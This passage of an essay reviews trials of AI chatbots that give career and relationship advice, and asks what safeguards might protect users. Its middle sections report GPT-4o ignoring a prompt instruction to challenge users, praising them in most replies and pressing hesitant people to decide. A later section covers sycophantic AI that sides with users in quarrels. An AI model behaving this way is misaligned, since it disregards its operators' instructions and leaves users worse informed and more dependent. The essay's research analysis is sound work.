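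This result is disappointing for anyone who hopes that a paragraph in a system prompt will protect users, but the trial wasn't a fair test of either safeguard. None of the eight versions told the model to state how confident it was, made people give their own view first, or set out options without recommending one. The line about deciding together was one of more than a dozen instructions, so its effect can't be separated from the rest. The researchers also told every participant to treat the advice with caution. Most people followed the advice anyway, but the trial can't show whether the warning helped because everyone received it.

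If the safety instructions improved the advice, people would have ended up better off even with no change in how often they followed it.

### Feeling worse, then the same

Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower on wellbeing than those who had talked about a hobby. Two to three weeks later, the groups no longer differed. The early gap may reflect the topic rather than harm from the advice, since discussing debt or a failing relationship for twenty minutes is naturally less cheerful than discussing gardening. Because everyone talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

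People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. This is probably because people ready to change something in their lives both act on suggestions and feel better. In each group, 6% to 8% of people got noticeably worse on short measures of depression or anxiety, with no clear difference between groups.

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that personal advice from AI has no lasting psychological benefit over casual conversation. Wellbeing after three weeks is the wrong measure for a choice like the student's. She might feel relieved three weeks after giving up her place but regret it a year later if the company lets her go.

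### Instructions that the model ignored

A prompt can also fail because the model doesn't follow it. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) examined this in an earlier trial of career reflection by Soh and other researchers. Over four days, young adults chose a career goal, picked an obstacle to work on, planned steps towards the goal and imagined their future. Some did this in conversation with GPT-4o, and others answered nearly identical questions on a plain online form. The researchers ran the trial first with 165 students, then with a national American sample of 277 people, of whom 224 finished.

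This comparison is unusually relevant because the chatbot was meant to ask questions and leave the choice to the user. In the larger study, people who had talked to it were slightly less committed to their career plans and more doubtful about them than people who had filled in the form. They also had a weaker sense of purpose in life. These differences were all small, with standardised effects of 0.08 or less.

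To find out why, Nepal and colleagues had language models code all 17,930 messages in the conversations, after checking the coding against human judgements. In the larger study, GPT-4o was instructed to keep replies to one or two sentences, not to validate everything automatically, and to ask gently challenging questions. It kept to the length limit in 72% of its replies, but it praised or reassured people in 52% and challenged them in only 1.2%, and 55% of participants never received a challenge. In the student study, where the prompt did not mention challenging people, the rate was 1.1%.

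So the instruction to challenge people had practically no effect. Another possible explanation for the AI Security Institute's result is that GPT-4o did not follow its instructions. The trial used the same model, and its instructions to decide "collaboratively" and help users "think deeply" also described a general manner, like "gently challenging". Luettgau and colleagues checked whether conversations stayed on topic and how much advice they contained, but not whether GPT-4o shared decisions with users. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but a developer can find out only by reading or coding the conversations. Nepal and colleagues recommend writing rules that are easy to check this way, such as allowing no praise in a message that asks for a decision.

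### When handing back the decision becomes pressure

The only behaviour clearly linked to a worse outcome was asking people to decide. The chatbot asked again if someone hesitated, whereas the online form asked for each decision only once. Excessive praise didn't explain the extra doubt, since people who received a lot of it did no worse than those who received little.

If the student said she wanted to find out about a year's leave before deciding whether to take the job or stay, a chatbot that behaved like this one would say that makes sense, then ask again which of the two she'd choose. In the larger study, about 15% of people's replies to requests for a decision didn't give one, and the chatbot nearly always asked again. Just over half of these exchanges then ended in a commitment, but people worded it less firmly than their other commitments (3.8 on a five-point scale, compared with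 about 4.3).

People who were asked to decide more often reported more doubt at the end, even after Nepal and colleagues adjusted for initial doubt. But the researchers did not assign the requests at random, and someone who can't make up their mind gets asked more often and is also likely to have doubts later. This was the only one of 32 links that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the smaller student study, the link was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. Nepal and colleagues had also predicted that people who were asked more often would keep more career options open and feel more torn by other people's opinions, but the results supported neither prediction.

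A student who becomes less sure of a poor plan has gained something. The programme's designers counted doubt as a failure because the programme was meant to help people settle on a plan, but the trial didn't assess whether anyone's plan was good.

Even so, the finding is a useful warning about autonomy prompts. "It's your decision, so which will it be?" is meant to respect the student's authority, but it can feel like a demand when she isn't ready to choose. A chatbot that leaves the decision to her should also accept "I don't know yet", and perhaps suggest what she could find out before the company's deadline.

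### Coaching compared with a questionnaire

Other trials of career coaching suggest that much of the benefit comes from the questions, whether or not an AI asks them. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) tested an AI career coach called Leon, based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, with 517 people. After two weeks, Leon's users had made about a third of a standard deviation more progress towards their goals than people with no support, but not significantly more overall progress than people who had answered a written questionnaire on similar topics. Leon did make people feel more accountable to someone, which seemed to help them make progress.

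Feeling accountable to a chatbot could help the student follow through on a decision to email the registry. It could also harm her by making her reluctant to change her mind after telling the chatbot that she's leaving university.

A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Letters from Future Self* (2025), 36 young adults spent a week on an exercise in which people exchange letters with an imagined future self. Some wrote both sides, while others received letters from an AI playing their future self or chatted with it. Exchanging letters with the AI made people more engaged, but the overall benefits for career thinking were similar across the groups. With about a dozen people in each group, only a very large difference would have shown up.

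Chatbots look better in trials where the comparison group gets no immediate help. *Putting AI into career coaching* (2026) randomly assigned 82 people to a scripted coaching chatbot or a waiting list, and the chatbot reduced negative feelings. But this comparison can't show whether a worksheet would have done the same. For a university with a small careers service, the cheapest first step may be a good set of written questions. Students could also answer these before using a chatbot.

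Two smaller studies come closer to measuring decisions. *Same Stories, Different Journeys* (2026) compared a chatbot based on other people's career stories with ordinary browsing on RedNote, a Chinese social media app. Its 24 students filled in a 34-item questionnaire on how difficult they found career decisions, before and after using one of the two. Nepal and colleagues mention a small pilot in which a chatbot built on self-determination theory reduced such difficulties more than a standard chatbot did. The theory holds that people stick more firmly to choices they feel are their own, so the pilot is probably the closest to a direct test of how a chatbot designed to support autonomy affects career decisions. It needs repeating with many more people. Making decisions easier is also an ambiguous goal, because a chatbot that simply told students what to do would achieve it too.

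### Five days of advice about relationships

A single conversation can't show the effects of regularly consulting a chatbot. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people discussed relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers set the topics, such as boundaries or how people show affection. One group's chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, another's had summaries of them, and a third's had a profile based on a long questionnaire.

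Most of the changes over the week had little to do with personalisation. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot each day, rated it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to act on its advice. The daily increases were small. Because every group used an AI, some of the change may reflect people getting used to the study.

On the first day of DeepMind's trial, people with either personalised chatbot were less willing to act on its advice than people with the ordinary one. The group whose chatbot had a profile gradually became as willing as the ordinary group. This seems to conflict with the AI Security Institute's finding that personalisation made people follow advice more often, but the institute's participants reported what they had done, while DeepMind's rated what they would do. The chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so people's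 reluctance must have come from its instructions rather than its knowledge of them.

After the last conversation, participants took a test of overreliance that was unrelated to relationships. They listed up to 20 possible uses for a paperclip, and expected to earn ten cents for each workable idea and two dollars extra if every idea was workable. An assistant offered 20 suggestions, of which ten were sensible, such as resetting a router, and ten were meant to be impossible, such as slicing bread. Overreliance was the number of impossible suggestions a participant included.

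Personalisation made no significant difference to it. An exploratory analysis found tentative evidence that people whose chatbot had a memory accepted more of the *sensible* suggestions. The task is a poor guide to how people treat advice. Some of the "impossible" uses are debatable, such as picking a deadbolt lock, and the student can't judge a forecast about her career as easily as anyone can judge whether a paperclip slices bread. Nobody took the test before the five days or without having used a chatbot, so the results also can't show whether a week of AI advice makes people rely on AI more.

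Participants also rated how comfortable they would be asking a chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend or an expert for personal advice. After five days they were most comfortable asking the chatbot. Participants whose chatbot had no background information, or only a memory of earlier conversations, had become less comfortable asking humans. There was no such decline among those whose chatbot had a profile of them from a questionnaire, and they were significantly more comfortable asking experts than people with the ordinary chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot using a questionnaire feels more like a machine and so replaces human advisers less easily.

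The trial had no comparison group that went without AI, so it can't prove that the chatbots caused the drop. But participants were assigned to groups at random, which makes the difference between the groups harder to dismiss. If the effect is real, it matters for one of the simplest ways to design for autonomy, naming a person to consult. The student's chatbot may tell her to see the university's money adviser just when talking to it has made that visit feel more awkward. Nobody has tested whether such a suggestion would counteract the effect.

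### Agreement that people prefer

Models often side with users in disputes. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) tested how this affects people. In one experiment, 804 people imagined being the person in a quarrel whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. GPT-4o had hidden instructions to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

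| With an AI that took the person's side | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the reply's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the AI again for such questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Each figure compares people whose AI took their side with people whose AI said they were wrong. There was no neutral AI, so the table can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. In people's own quarrels, nobody knew who was right, so some of those who became surer they were right may have had good reason. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions, such as whether people thought they should apologise, but didn't check whether anyone did.

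Still, a short conversation changed how people saw a conflict from their own lives. The student's view of her tutor could change in the same way, and a chatbot that agrees with her complaint could make her less likely to ask him.

Nepal's finding that praise did no measurable harm is consistent with this one, because the two studies concern different things. A chatbot praises the student if it tells her she has thought carefully, but if it tells her that her tutor let her down, it is judging the tutor without having the tutor's account. In Cheng's live conversations, the agreeable model's replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain the harm. If so, asking the student how her tutor would describe the same events is a promising remedy.

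People couldn't easily tell that the agreeable AI was biased, and called it objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. A safeguard that depends on users noticing flattery is therefore unlikely to work. One that users have to switch on is also unlikely to work, since many would choose the chatbot that agrees with them. Developers would do better to change the model's default behavior, but they have a commercial reason not to, because people in both experiments said they were more likely to return to the agreeable AI.

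A good safeguard may put off fewer users than these figures suggest. Cheng's comparison AI was instructed to condemn the user. Few people would enjoy using such an AI, and a company would be unwise to sell it. A chatbot that asked about the tutor's side, without ruling on who was right, might lose far fewer users. People also gave their ratings minutes after the conversation, before they could find out whether the advice was good. A company could ask again a month later and might find that some people had come to appreciate a reply they disliked at first, though no trial described here has checked this.

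### Following people's decisions

None of these trials varied the chatbot's stated confidence or recorded whether people left a course or changed jobs and later regretted it. None of the career trials tested whether people became dependent on the chatbot. Meanwhile, young people are already using tools such as ChatGPT to explore careers, according to FE News' *Why We Need Better Evidence*. The article introduces a review of AI in career guidance by the Nuffield Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute, two British research organisations.

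A trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists register experiments, may help show how generative AI affects college students' career decisions. A researcher at the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen planned the trial, with an end date of March 2026.

Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026), in *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*, ran a large randomised experiment with the French public employment service and tracked whether job seekers found work. The experiment tested digital support, not a chatbot. Most such tools encourage people to consider a wider range of occupations, but that would not have addressed the problem of a large group of pessimistic job seekers, who searched too little and aimed too low. Support designed to motivate them increased their search effort, raised the lowest wage they would accept and improved their chances of finding work.

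A trial of the two safeguards would need to be large. Suppose 20% of students who consult an ordinary chatbot about leaving their degree regret their choice a year later, and a safeguard would cut this to 15%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, the number of students needed in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.15 \times 0.85]}{(0.20 - 0.15)^2} \approx 900$$

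That rules out studies with a few dozen participants, but the AI Security Institute had about 1,000 people on each side of its comparisons. It could have tested stated confidence instead of one of its three changes without adding participants. Finding 1,800 students who are actually thinking of leaving would be harder, and several universities would probably have to take part.

The researchers couldn't ethically plant wrong advice in conversations about real decisions, but they wouldn't need to, because chatbots already make mistakes. Careers advisers could read the conversations without knowing which version of the chatbot each student had used, and mark each recommendation as sound or unsound. The researchers could then compare how often students in each group had followed the sound recommendations and the unsound ones.
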